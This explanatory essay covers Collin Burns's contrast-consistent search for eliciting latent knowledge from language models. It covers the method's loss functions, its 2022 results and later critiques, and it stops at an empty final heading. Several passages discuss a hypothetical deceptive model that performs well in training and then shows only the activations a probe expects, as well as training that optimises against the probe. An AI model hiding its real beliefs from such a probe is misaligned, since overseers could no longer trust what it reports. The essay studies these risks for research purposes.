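# Collin Burns's plan for using contrast-consistent search to find out what superhuman models know

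## The problem Burns posed and his case for doing without human labels

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To predict well, it has to learn about the world the text describes, and as models improve they may learn things that no person knows. Asking a model for this information may not reveal it, because the model's answer is also a prediction of text, and the most likely continuation can be false. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned when people cannot check the answer is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

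In December 2022 Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed an approach to this problem on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing alignment research. His post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), accompanied a paper from the same month by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The paper introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a model's internal state to sort statements into true and false without human labels. The post is mostly about why such a method might still work on models that know far more than people do. Burns called it a rough sketch and warned that he often changed his mind, more about the details than the broad intuitions.

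### Knowledge that people cannot check

Paul Christiano and his research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had described ELK about a year earlier. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning system predicts extremely well what they will record over the next hour. The diamond might stay in place, or someone might tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. The predicted footage is the same in both futures. The system may well have distinguished between them while making its prediction, but the footage doesn't show which one it expects.

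In his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano makes a similar point about ordinary video. A model that predicts the next frame may infer the positions and velocities of objects because they help it predict. He argues that recovering such knowledge would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely, even if it worked only where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to describe it to a person.

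Burns illustrated the problem with an imagined language model, GPT-n, a distant successor to OpenAI's GPT-3 that learns to predict news articles from their dates of publication. If it were good enough, it could write next year's news when given a date next year. Such a model would in an important sense understand the world better than any person. But its output would be a guess at what a newspaper will print, and newspapers print mistakes. Burns complained that nobody knew how to recover the model's own beliefs, even in principle.

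Burns was more or less content with ARC's definition of honesty and did not rely on a theory of belief. His practical test was whether it would be fine to act as though the model's reports were true. He preferred "honest" to "truthful" because he wanted to recover what a model holds internally without specifying the truth from outside.

Training a model on human approval would not reliably make it truthful about things people cannot check. People mark the claims they believe, and the training makes similar claims more likely. Suppose GPT-n outputs the claim that a reactor design is safe, for reasons no engineer can follow. If raters reject whatever they cannot follow, the model learns to keep to claims people can already assess, and its extra knowledge goes unused. If they accept what sounds right, it learns to produce claims that sound right, some of them false. Burns and colleagues point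 out that a model trained to imitate human writing reproduces human errors, and that one trained on ratings can make errors the raters miss.

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the usual way of finding out what a model contains as some variation on asking it. Burns wanted to bypass the answer and look inside. While a network processes a sentence it computes a long list of numbers at each layer. These are its activations, and one can treat them as a vector *h*. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property off *h* while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual kind is linear:

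*p*(true) = σ(θ · *h* + *b*)

Here θ is a vector of weights, which acts as a direction in the space of activations, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The further *h* lies along θ, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Researchers usually find θ using statements that people have already labelled true or false. But people can supply those labels only where they know the answer, so such a probe has the same problem as training on approval. Burns wanted to find θ without labels.

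### From present models to superhuman ones

This problem was hard to study in 2022, when models were at human level at best. Burns thought much theoretical alignment work was ungrounded or intractable, and he worried that much experimental work used methods that would stop working on superhuman systems. Even if a method makes GPT-3 truthful, further argument is needed before expecting it to do the same for GPT-n.

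Burns argues that human feedback is more or less enough for GPT-3, because people can judge most of what it produces, but that they cannot do this for GPT-n. If a method learns from human labels, those labels are mostly right up to the human level and missing or unreliable beyond it, so success below that level is weak evidence that the method will work above it. A method that never uses labels runs the same way whether or not people know the answers, so its success on questions they can check is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. Researchers can run such a method without labels and use them only afterwards, to score the results.

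Doing without human labels removes one reason to expect failure on superhuman models, but it gives no positive reason to expect success. Burns claimed only that unsupervised methods are more likely to carry over "all else equal", and he named something that might not be equal. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that, whereas a superhuman model might also represent what it takes to be true itself. A method could then succeed on the 2022 models by finding the human view, and still find the human view in GPT-n, when researchers would want the model's own. In a comment under the post, Christiano raised a related reservation, that the human level matters for language models whatever the method, because they learn from human-level text.

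Later work took up a drawback of doing without labels. *Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which stress-tests existing methods of this family, includes among its challenges tasks beyond the model's abilities, on which an unsupervised method might still return a confident prediction. If no person can answer the question either, nobody would have a label to check that prediction against.

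Burns used "unsupervised" in a strict sense, so the paper's method uses only the model's activations, not human labels or the model's answers. The output of any raw pretrained model is unsupervised in a weak sense, since nobody labelled the text it learned from, but he thought this sense too lax. GPT-3's outputs are essentially predictions of what people would say, so a method that relies on them indirectly relies on human opinion.

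One commenter thought "contrastive" was a more precise word. CCS learns from pairs made of the same question answered "Yes" and "No", and finding examples that reliably contrast is generally as hard as labelling them, though it is easy for yes-or-no questions. Burns was happy with both words. He agreed that open-ended questions are less straightforward, but he thought true-or-false questions captured the core difficulty, because with a reliable test of truth one could generate many free-form answers and discard those that fail.

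### Why it might be possible at all

Burns believed alignment researchers had neglected unsupervised methods mainly because it seemed hopeless to try to tell whether a model "thinks" a sentence is true without relying on its answers or on sentences already labeled true or false. He offered three intuitions for why it might be possible.

One reason a language model might represent truth is that networks learn to represent whatever helps them with their task. Vision models develop detectors for edges, and language models come to represent syntax and sentiment. A passage of true statements will probably continue with more true statements, so a model that keeps track of whether the text so far is true should predict the rest better. But on text people wrote, tracking what the writer believed would help about as much, which fits Burns's own guess about what the models of 2022 represented.

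Burns also expected useful features to have a simple form. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had proposed that the features of neural networks "correspond to directions". A well-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Burns cited evidence of the same structure for sentiment. He also cited vision networks trained without any information about categories. A linear probe on their activations can classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with high accuracy. If truth is represented the same way, the search only has to find a vector θ, rather than consider every possible function of the activations.

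Burns said he would bet that this would more or less hold for the first superhuman models. But he argued by analogy from things people recognise easily, such as sentiment and the contents of photographs, and none of his examples involves a fact that nobody knows. He made clear that he was predicting, and that the paper had not shown, that future models would represent truth in a simple way where humans don't know the answer.

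CCS is based on the remaining intuition, which is that truth is logically consistent. If a statement is true, its negation is false. Few other properties behave this way. A sentence and its negation can both be gloomy, for example, or both be about football. One can therefore look for a direction in a model's activations along which statements and their negations always have opposite values, without knowing which are true. Burns and colleagues reported that this kind of search classified text accurately across a wide range of tasks.

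A feature that represents truth must give opposite readings for a statement and its negation, but so would a feature that represents the opinions of any consistent person or the claims of a consistent liar. Burns called such features "truth-like" and expected a model to contain only a few, so that further tests could pick out the one that represents truth.

### Two limits Burns accepted

In its work on ELK, ARC looks for solutions that hold in the worst case, but Burns was content with one that works on the networks people actually build. He thought that exploiting regularities these networks happen to have would help and might be necessary.

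A commenter regretted this, arguing that a solution that relies on incidental properties probably cannot withstand optimisation. If a developer uses the probe's output as a training reward, training favours any activations that the probe scores as true, including those it scores wrongly. The commenter took this case seriously, and worried less about a model that manipulates its own thoughts to fool the probe. Even a fragile probe would still be useful as a check on other techniques, provided nobody optimised against it too hard.

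Burns agreed that the proposal as stated would not be robust enough, but this didn't bother him much. He saw a natural sub-problem that was easier to work on and contained a large part of the difficulty. He thought that even without optimisation, a solution could give people something like an aligned superintelligent oracle, which they could question and use to build sturdier solutions. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means the plan delivers less than the robustly honest models Burns hoped for at the start of the post. People can use a probe that breaks under training to learn what a model believes, but developers still could not use it to train a model to be honest.

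Burns also restricted the problem by assuming that GPT-n is not actively deceptive, meaning that it does not try to obscure its representations. A commenter suggested that a deceptive model might never learn to represent the truth in a readable way. If it understood its situation, it could perform well in training and afterwards produce only the activations that go with what a human would believe. The commenter conceded that this was close to a worst case, but expected any plan like Burns's to need a check during training that selects against this behavior.

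This objection is to something Burns did not claim. He listed detecting lies by actively deceptive models among the things his paper had not shown, and said he would not be surprised if the method needed changes for that setting. Another reader took the work as a good existence proof for any model "that isn't actively fighting back", which seems to describe its scope correctly. How much this restriction matters depends on how often future models deceive, and Burns's argument has no bearing on that.

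### Labels or simplicity

Christiano mostly agreed with Burns's post but thought it focused on the wrong distinction. In his view, how simply a model represents truth matters much more than whether a method is supervised or unsupervised.

A probe trained on questions people can answer could learn at least two rules that fit the labels: report what is true, or report what a person would think is true. These rules give different answers only where people are wrong or ignorant, and there are no good labels for those questions. Which rule the probe learns depends on regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training. If truth is a direction in activation space, honest reporting is much simpler than almost any way of calculating answers that look true, and a regularised supervised probe should find it. If truth is represented in some tangled way, the supervised probe may well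 fail, but so may most unsupervised methods, which also depend on simple structure. Christiano added that any available labels could only make a method more likely to work. He saw the value of unsupervised methods mostly in validation, because if a method performs well only with labels, one should probably suspect that it has overfitted to them.

Burns called this a helpful clarification and basically accepted the point about validation. This concession doesn't undermine his methodological argument, which was about how much researchers can infer about future models from success on today's. He also agreed that many unsupervised methods, such as clustering, need truth to have a simple representation. But he described his goal more broadly, as finding a set of properties, such as consistency under negation, that only truth has in full. He was optimistic that researchers could specify enough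 of these properties, and doubted that human oversight would help much in doing so. He also didn't think CCS strictly needed a linear direction. In preliminary experiments, a small nonlinear network performed similarly to the linear probe, though less reliably.

Burns's answer matters most when a model has a compact representation of what people would say, a case where Christiano's argument is weaker. A model that learned from human text may already contain one, perhaps a direction as simple as the one for truth. Favoring simplicity would then not help a probe find truth rather than human opinion. Checking for consistency under negation would not help either, because human opinion is also consistent in this way, so Burns's approach needs at least one further property that truth has and human opinion lacks.

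## Contrast-consistent search and what explains its results

CCS uses only one property of truth, consistency under negation. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of texts in which exactly one text is true, and they required its answers to be confident as well as consistent.

### How CCS answers a question

The method starts from yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, which is the question followed by "Yes" and the question followed by "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), *h*⁺ for the first text and *h*⁻ for the second.

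The two texts behind these vectors differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. A probe that detected only the final word would look perfectly consistent while answering "Yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the *h*⁺ vectors from each of them, then do the same separately for the *h*⁻ vectors. Both groups then have a mean of zero, which removes the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts.

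A linear probe, *p* = σ(θ · *h* + *b*), turns each adjusted vector into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training looks for the θ and *b* that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The confidence loss would not be enough alone, since a probe that gives 0 to every text minimises it. After training, *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and CCS averages them:

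answer = ½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)]

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The averaged answer is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes". If the probe had given 0.5 to both texts, the consistency loss would have been zero and the confidence loss 0.25.

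Swapping the probabilities, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.2 and the "No" text gets 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer to 0.15, which means "No". A probe that gets every question wrong can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues used the test set's labels to score the predictions both ways round, and reported the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information from each test set, but it is still supervision, and it means that CCS could never score below 50%.

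In an appendix they described a way to do without the labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite classes, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. The class the probe assigns to the joined statement is then the false one. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### The results of 2022

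Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all of them small and old by current standards, and on ten datasets covering tasks such as sentiment, news topics, story completion and common sense. They compared it with the models' own answers. Raw zero-shot accuracy is how often the model's answer is right when it gets no worked examples. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy corrects for a model's bias towards one answer by moving the threshold until it gives each answer half the time. As a ceiling they used a supervised probe, which learned from the same activations with the correct labels. The accuracies, in percent, were:

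| Model | Raw zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

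CCS closes 8.4 points of the 20.9-point gap between raw zero-shot accuracy and the supervised probe's accuracy, or about 40%. Measured from calibrated zero-shot accuracy, it closes 4.0 of 16.5 points, or about 24%. Christiano, commenting on Burns's post, put the share at about half, which is higher than either figure. The average gain also depends heavily on T5, where CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 12.7 points, compared with an average of less than 2 points on the other four models.

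Christiano was not surprised that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers, since a model should contain a cleanly represented feature close to whatever it is about to output. He therefore put more weight on how far CCS outperformed them. He also thought the gap between CCS and the supervised probe was hard to interpret, because labels probably help identify the task as well as locate the answer. Burns agreed that a model should contain such a feature, but he would have expected to need labels to find it.

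If CCS only recovered what a model was about to output, it should fail when the output is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with a series of questions and absurd answers, one of which placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

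The prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy just by being unlike the model's usual input, since a footnote in the paper reports that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects. On film reviews, the prefix made irrelevant tokens such as numbers more likely than "positive" and "negative". The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that UnifiedQA was giving false answers while still representing the true ones. The CCS result also depended on where the researchers read the activations. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as the zero-shot one.

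An experiment on DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS can find information the output lacks. DeBERTa was trained to fill in masked words, so its outputs mean little when the text has no masks. The researchers gave it product reviews without masks and put the label in the middle of the prompt to make the output at the last token even less informative. CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs. The experiment used only one dataset, and sentiment is one of the easier tasks.

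### Why a low loss does not identify truth

Burns and colleagues explained these results by the logical structure of truth, which they thought few other features share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any yes-or-no property of the questions. Take some arbitrary property, such as having an even number of letters, and let *g* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for questions that don't. Consider a probe with *p*⁺ = *g* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *g*. Then:

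loss = [*g* − (1 − (1 − *g*))]² + [min(*g*, 1 − *g*)]² = 0 + 0

answer = ½[*g* + (1 − (1 − *g*))] = *g*

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and all it reports is whether the question has an even number of letters. (The function σ never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe could only come very close.)

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Given any probe, one can construct another that has the same loss but gives any chosen set of answers. This works because swapping two probabilities, such as the 0.9 and 0.2 in the worked example, reverses an answer without changing the loss, and one can do this for only some of the questions. The published proof instead replaces each *p* with 1 − *p*, which requires a corrected confidence loss because the original penalizes two low probabilities less than two high ones.

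Both theorems are about which probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find them. To report an arbitrary property, a linear probe needs a direction along which the activations are high both when the question has the property and the text ends in "Yes" and when the question lacks it and the text ends in "No". If the property is that the correct answer is "Yes", this combination is the truth of the text, which there is some reason for a model to represent. It is much less obvious why a model would represent the combination for a property based on the number of letters.

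Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the model, and they know of no robust argument that these will favour knowledge. In their experiments, CCS sometimes found an irrelevant word or a character's opinion instead of the correct answer. The loss function therefore doesn't guarantee that CCS will find truth, and any reason to expect it to must come from how models represent truth and how researchers build the contrast pairs.

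### Contrast pairs, variance and the loss

Burns and colleagues had already tried a simpler method on the same pairs. They subtracted *h*⁻ from *h*⁺ for each question, found the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This method scored 70.1% on average, against 71.2% for CCS. The researcher Scott Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs drive almost all of CCS's performance and that its new loss adds little. Farquhar and colleagues say their own experiments largely support this.

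This does not make consistency irrelevant, as Emmons himself pointed out. Write *a* for the value of *h*⁺ along some direction and *c* for the value of *h*⁻. Since both have a mean of zero, the variance of their difference is

E[(*a* − *c*)²] = E[*a*²] + E[*c*²] − 2E[*ac*]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when *a* and *c* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The top principal component therefore already favours roughly what CCS was designed to find. Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, proposed a different loss that, at one setting, produces a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS. That setting was not the best one, and with a better one the new loss reached a higher test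 accuracy than CCS, though they call this result tentative.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with each part of the CCS loss separately on a later model, Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, close to that of full CCS, but between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss, which expresses the logical idea behind the method. A direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, so its consistency loss is low even though it doesn't represent anything. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which in these datasets often separate true texts from false ones.

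They also found a limit to Emmons's conclusion. When they read the activations at the answer itself, the principal component did about as well as CCS on most datasets. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer, the principal component scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. A lower-ranked component of the same differences scored at least 92% on each of the three, so the pairs still contained the information, but truth no longer accounted for the most variation.

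Schouten and Bloem concluded that the two values should be opposite relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. One version of their method finds the unit vector θ that minimizes the sum of (θ · *h*⁺)(θ · *h*⁻) over all pairs. Each product is strongly negative only when the two values are far from zero and have opposite signs. This is an eigenproblem, a standard problem in linear algebra with an exact solution, so unlike in CCS, the result does not depend on a random starting point. Solving it also gives a ranked list of directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that indicates how strongly the pairs contrast along it.

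The new method matched CCS's accuracy where CCS was reliable. Where CCS varied from run to run, no single direction had an eigenvalue that stood out, which suggests why the runs differed. CCS averaged 59% on COPA, one of the original ten datasets, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The new method's top direction on COPA turned out to represent whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. Nobody had added this contrast to the dataset, but the two options often differ in pleasantness as well as in plausibility. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

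### How reliable the method is

Of his three worries about applying CCS to GPT-n, Burns listed reliability first and considered it the least serious. He called the method a prototype with plenty of easy improvements left. He said it still occasionally did no better than chance and seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which, like GPT-3, write text one token at a time. EleutherAI also found that CCS's effectiveness varied widely across runs, datasets and models.

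Chance is also the wrong baseline, as Fabien Roger (2023) showed in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, again using test labels to choose the better of the two readings. On some easy datasets they averaged about 75%. Burns replied that CCS was still far ahead, since going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. That is right, but CCS still accounts for less of the accuracy than a comparison with 50% suggests.

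Roger then trained CCS 20 times in a row, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that picking out the model's beliefs might be hard. Burns wanted to know whether the 20 probes sort statements in the same way, in which case he would regard them as equivalent. Another of Roger's results gives some support to the idea that they are equivalent. When he removed the direction between the average true statement and the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%, as one would expect if the 20 probes were partial readings of one underlying feature.

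His finding about the loss is harder to answer. A probe that gives 0.4 to every text has a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. On questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this, because they gave both answers probabilities near 1 or both near 0. Their averaged predictions were often right anyway, since they tended to give the correct answer the higher probability. Burns did not think the distinction between training and test questions was essential for an unsupervised method, which can train on the questions one wants answered. But if a probe is consistent only on its training questions, its consistency there is weak evidence that it has found truth.

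*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the two possible answers were correct equally often in every training set in the original experiments, and reports that CCS can fail without this balance. Subtracting the means probably contributes to the failure. If "Yes" is nearly always correct, the mean representation of the "Yes" texts is close to that of a typical true text, and subtracting it removes much of the variation that truth would otherwise cause. Researchers can balance a dataset when they know the answers, but could not do so for questions that only GPT-n can answer.

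Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Philosophical Studies* that CCS failed to learn the truth of sentences in several experimental settings. According to Schouten and Bloem's summary of this work, CCS may have failed because it had learned another feature. One candidate is the difference between positive and negative labels, which subtracting the means may not always remove.

### Burns's claims and a later verdict

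Burns claimed that one can classify answers as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy from activations alone, and that this works in some cases where the outputs are unreliable. The first claim mostly holds up after the later experiments, with the qualifications about test labels and random probes. The evidence for the second comes largely from the DeBERTa experiment, given the footnote about correct prefixes. Burns wrote that the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or that the approach could recover superhuman knowledge. He also did not think the method was ready for actual use.

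A later review on LessWrong credited the paper with bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a wider audience and showing that simple techniques could make progress on it. But the reviewer thought the results were somewhat overstated, attributed the performance to the contrast pairs, and no longer considered the basic version of CCS especially promising. The reviewer rated Burns's post highly, found it much more nuanced than the paper, and singled out its list of what the paper does and does not show. Another commenter thought the ideas in the post seemed quite good, but had gained much of their following because many readers dramatically overrated the experiments.

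## The argument that the approach could reach a superhuman model's beliefs

Burns saw two serious ways that even a reliable version of CCS could fail on GPT-n. In what he called Worry 2, GPT-n knows the answer to a question, but its activations don't represent whether a given sentence about it is true. In Worry 3, the activations do represent this, but the probe finds some other truth-like feature, such as what a human would say. Burns thought researchers could probably deal with both.

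### Whether the model would connect its knowledge to sentences

Burns compared the situation in Worry 2 to that of MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games at a superhuman level. MuZero has superhuman concepts, but nothing connects them to language, so it has no representation of whether the sentence "Black is winning" is true. GPT-n does process sentences, but it might have little use for working out whether each one is true.

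Burns hypothesized that GPT-n would represent the truth of sentences, including those only it can evaluate, in much the same way as current models represent features correlated with the truth of ordinary sentences. If it didn't, he expected that GPT-n would be easy to modify so that it did. He supported this with two claims.

Claim 1 starts from an imaginary list of very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't, each followed by the correct answer. Nobody could write this list, but Burns predicted that if GPT-n received it as a prompt, it would answer the next question of the same kind correctly, because a good predictor given a run of correct answers should predict another one. He thought this might require slight changes to the usual training.

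According to Claim 2, a model that can do this will also represent internally whether a text is true. Truth would be something GPT-n infers about the speaker, and it would help with predicting what the speaker says next. Burns noted that a language model may simulate several speakers at once. One can write its prediction as a weighted average over the possible speakers *k*:

P(next word) = Σₖ P(speaker *k* | text so far) × P(next word | speaker *k*, text so far)

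If the prompt suggests more than a negligible chance that the speaker is superhuman and truthful, GPT-n can improve its prediction by working out what that speaker would say, and therefore what is true. Burns also thought it was much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer, and a probe only needs the model to consider it.

The difficulty is that GPT-n learns from text by human authors, and a prompt can make it simulate a truthful superhuman speaker only if it has learned how to do so in training. One commenter suggested that GPT-n might instead represent what the most accurate human authors would say. This feature could be used to answer new questions, but it would reproduce any mistakes those authors share. Burns agreed that this was likely by default in many settings, but he thought that representing truth itself would improve predictions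 in at least some settings, such as the one in Claim 1, and suspected that this would be enough.

Christiano was also most concerned about Worry 2, especially for models that never learn from human text. He wanted to know whether such methods would work on a network trained to play Go. He accepted Claim 1, and Claim 2 on a suitable reading of "represent". He thought the key question was whether truth is simpler to decode from the activations than the answer that minimises the training loss.

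Suppose GPT-n knows that a reactor is unsafe and that the newspapers will call it safe. The answer that minimises the loss is "safe". The network has to output this answer, so its last layers probably contain it in an easily readable form. Its knowledge that the reactor is unsafe might be spread across the activations in a way that no simple probe could read.

Christiano still gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would be the simpler of the two, at least for some time past human level. He thought something "kind of crazy" would have to happen for all of Burns's approaches to fail. Burns put his own hypothesis at about 75–80% and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. But he said most of his probability came from the clause about modifying GPT-n, which leaves less than 40% for a GPT-n that represents truth this way without modification. His optimism therefore depends largely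 on developers finding a suitable modification, and they would have to judge whether it worked on questions they can't answer.

Burns also asked Christiano for a reason to think that truth in future models will differ from sentiment in current ones. One possible reason is that a text's sentiment is usually apparent from its wording and affects how human authors continue it. If no author knows whether a sentence is true, its truth will often make no difference to what authors write next, so a model trained on their text gains little by working out whether the sentence is true.

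### How general truth directions are in current models

Experiments on current models can at least show whether a single direction represents truth across different kinds of text. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on eight Llama models, using human-labelled affirmative statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and classes of animal. They then tested the probes on the negations of those statements. Negations are a useful test because a probe that only detects whether a city and a country belong together would get them wrong.

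A probe succeeded on a topic if it scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one more than half the time, which is a weak standard. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, the weakest model. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. On a network with random weights, they did little or no better than chance, so the probes did not create the structure.

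With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well for "or" on three of the topics. They worked on exam questions, trivia, and questions about a passage in the prompt too. Putting wrong worked examples in the exam prompts made almost no difference. The researchers also sampled answers to trivia questions and kept the 80% that a probe classified as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

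The representation became more consistent as the models became more capable, which is encouraging for Burns because his argument is about still more capable models. But all of the statements concerned things that people know, where truth and accepted human belief coincide. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap of the two, and they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. Their results therefore bear on Worry 2 but provide almost no evidence about Worry 3.

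### Four hypotheses for finding the right feature

Burns agreed that Worry 3 was likely to be a problem by default. His answer to it consists of four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them with something like CCS.
3. One of them is whether the input is actually true.
4. Researchers can pick out that one without labels.

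For the first, Burns argued that on a random question it may help GPT-n to consider whether an answer is true and whether a human would think it is true. It would rarely help to consider what Bill Gates in particular would think, unless the prompt asked about him.

To find all the features, Burns suggested searching for one with a low CCS loss, then for another that also has a low loss but is decorrelated from the first, and so on. However, the two features that matter most, the model's beliefs and human opinion, may be strongly correlated. If they agree on 90% of questions and each answer is "Yes" half the time, the correlation between their answers is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a search that required uncorrelated answers would find one and exclude the other. The search would have to allow some correlation, or use mostly questions on which the two are likely to differ.

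If Burns's answer to Worry 2 is right, the third hypothesis follows. The remaining step is to choose among *N* candidates, which takes log₂ *N* bits of information. Burns usually imagined 1 to 3 bits, or two to eight candidates. He thought even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different, and that reaching the point where only this choice remains might be almost the full problem.

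### How many directions are consistent

A commenter thought even a few thousand truth-like features would be an optimistic estimate. The argument uses a simple example in which a model represents each fact on its own axis. With three facts, the activations for the statements are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and negating a statement reverses the sign of its vector.

The direction θ = (1, 1, −1) gives the first two statements a score of 1 and their negations −1, and it gives the third statement −1 and its negation 1. Every statement has the opposite score from its negation, so the direction is perfectly consistent, and multiplying θ by a large enough number makes the probe arbitrarily confident. The same is true for every other choice of signs. Only one of these 2³ = 8 directions classifies all three statements correctly, so choosing it takes 3 bits.

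With *d* facts there are 2^*d* consistent directions, and choosing one takes *d* bits. Ten facts give 1,024 directions, the number of candidates Burns allowed for, and a hundred would require 100 bits. The arbitrary-feature theorems left open whether a linear probe could express the unwanted answers, but in this example it can express all of them.

The commenter did not expect real models to give each fact its own axis, but a model might well represent facts in groups, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. If truth later became useful to the model, it could select the right combination of these groups without building anything new. Every other combination would be just as consistent, and there would be even more directions that are only approximately consistent. The commenter thought the research might still work if someone could supply thousands of bits of information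 to identify the right combination. Human labels could supply some of them, since one known answer would determine the sign of a whole group, but labels would not help with a group of facts that nobody knows.

Another commenter replied that the number of features can't grow exponentially, because a network has a limited number of parameters to store them in. If the best depth for a network grows with the logarithm of its width *d*, the number of parameters grows roughly as *d*² log *d*, and so does the maximum number of features. For a model as wide as GPT-J, where *d* is 4,096, this comes to about 200 million, ignoring constant factors. Choosing one of 200 million candidates takes about 28 bits. That is more than Burns hoped for but far less than 4,096, and most of those features would be unrelated to truth.

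The first commenter answered that "feature" in the original argument meant any direction with a low CCS loss, whether or not the network computes anything with it. The commenter thought that requiring candidates to be features in the stricter sense might improve CCS, but didn't know what the requirement should be. Both commenters seem to be right. Burns's first hypothesis is about what GPT-n represents, and the limit on parameters supports it to some extent. His second hypothesis relies on a search that can't distinguish those representations from other consistent directions. The search may still tend to find them if they account for more of the variation in the activations, but this would have to be tested.

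### Features for the beliefs of others

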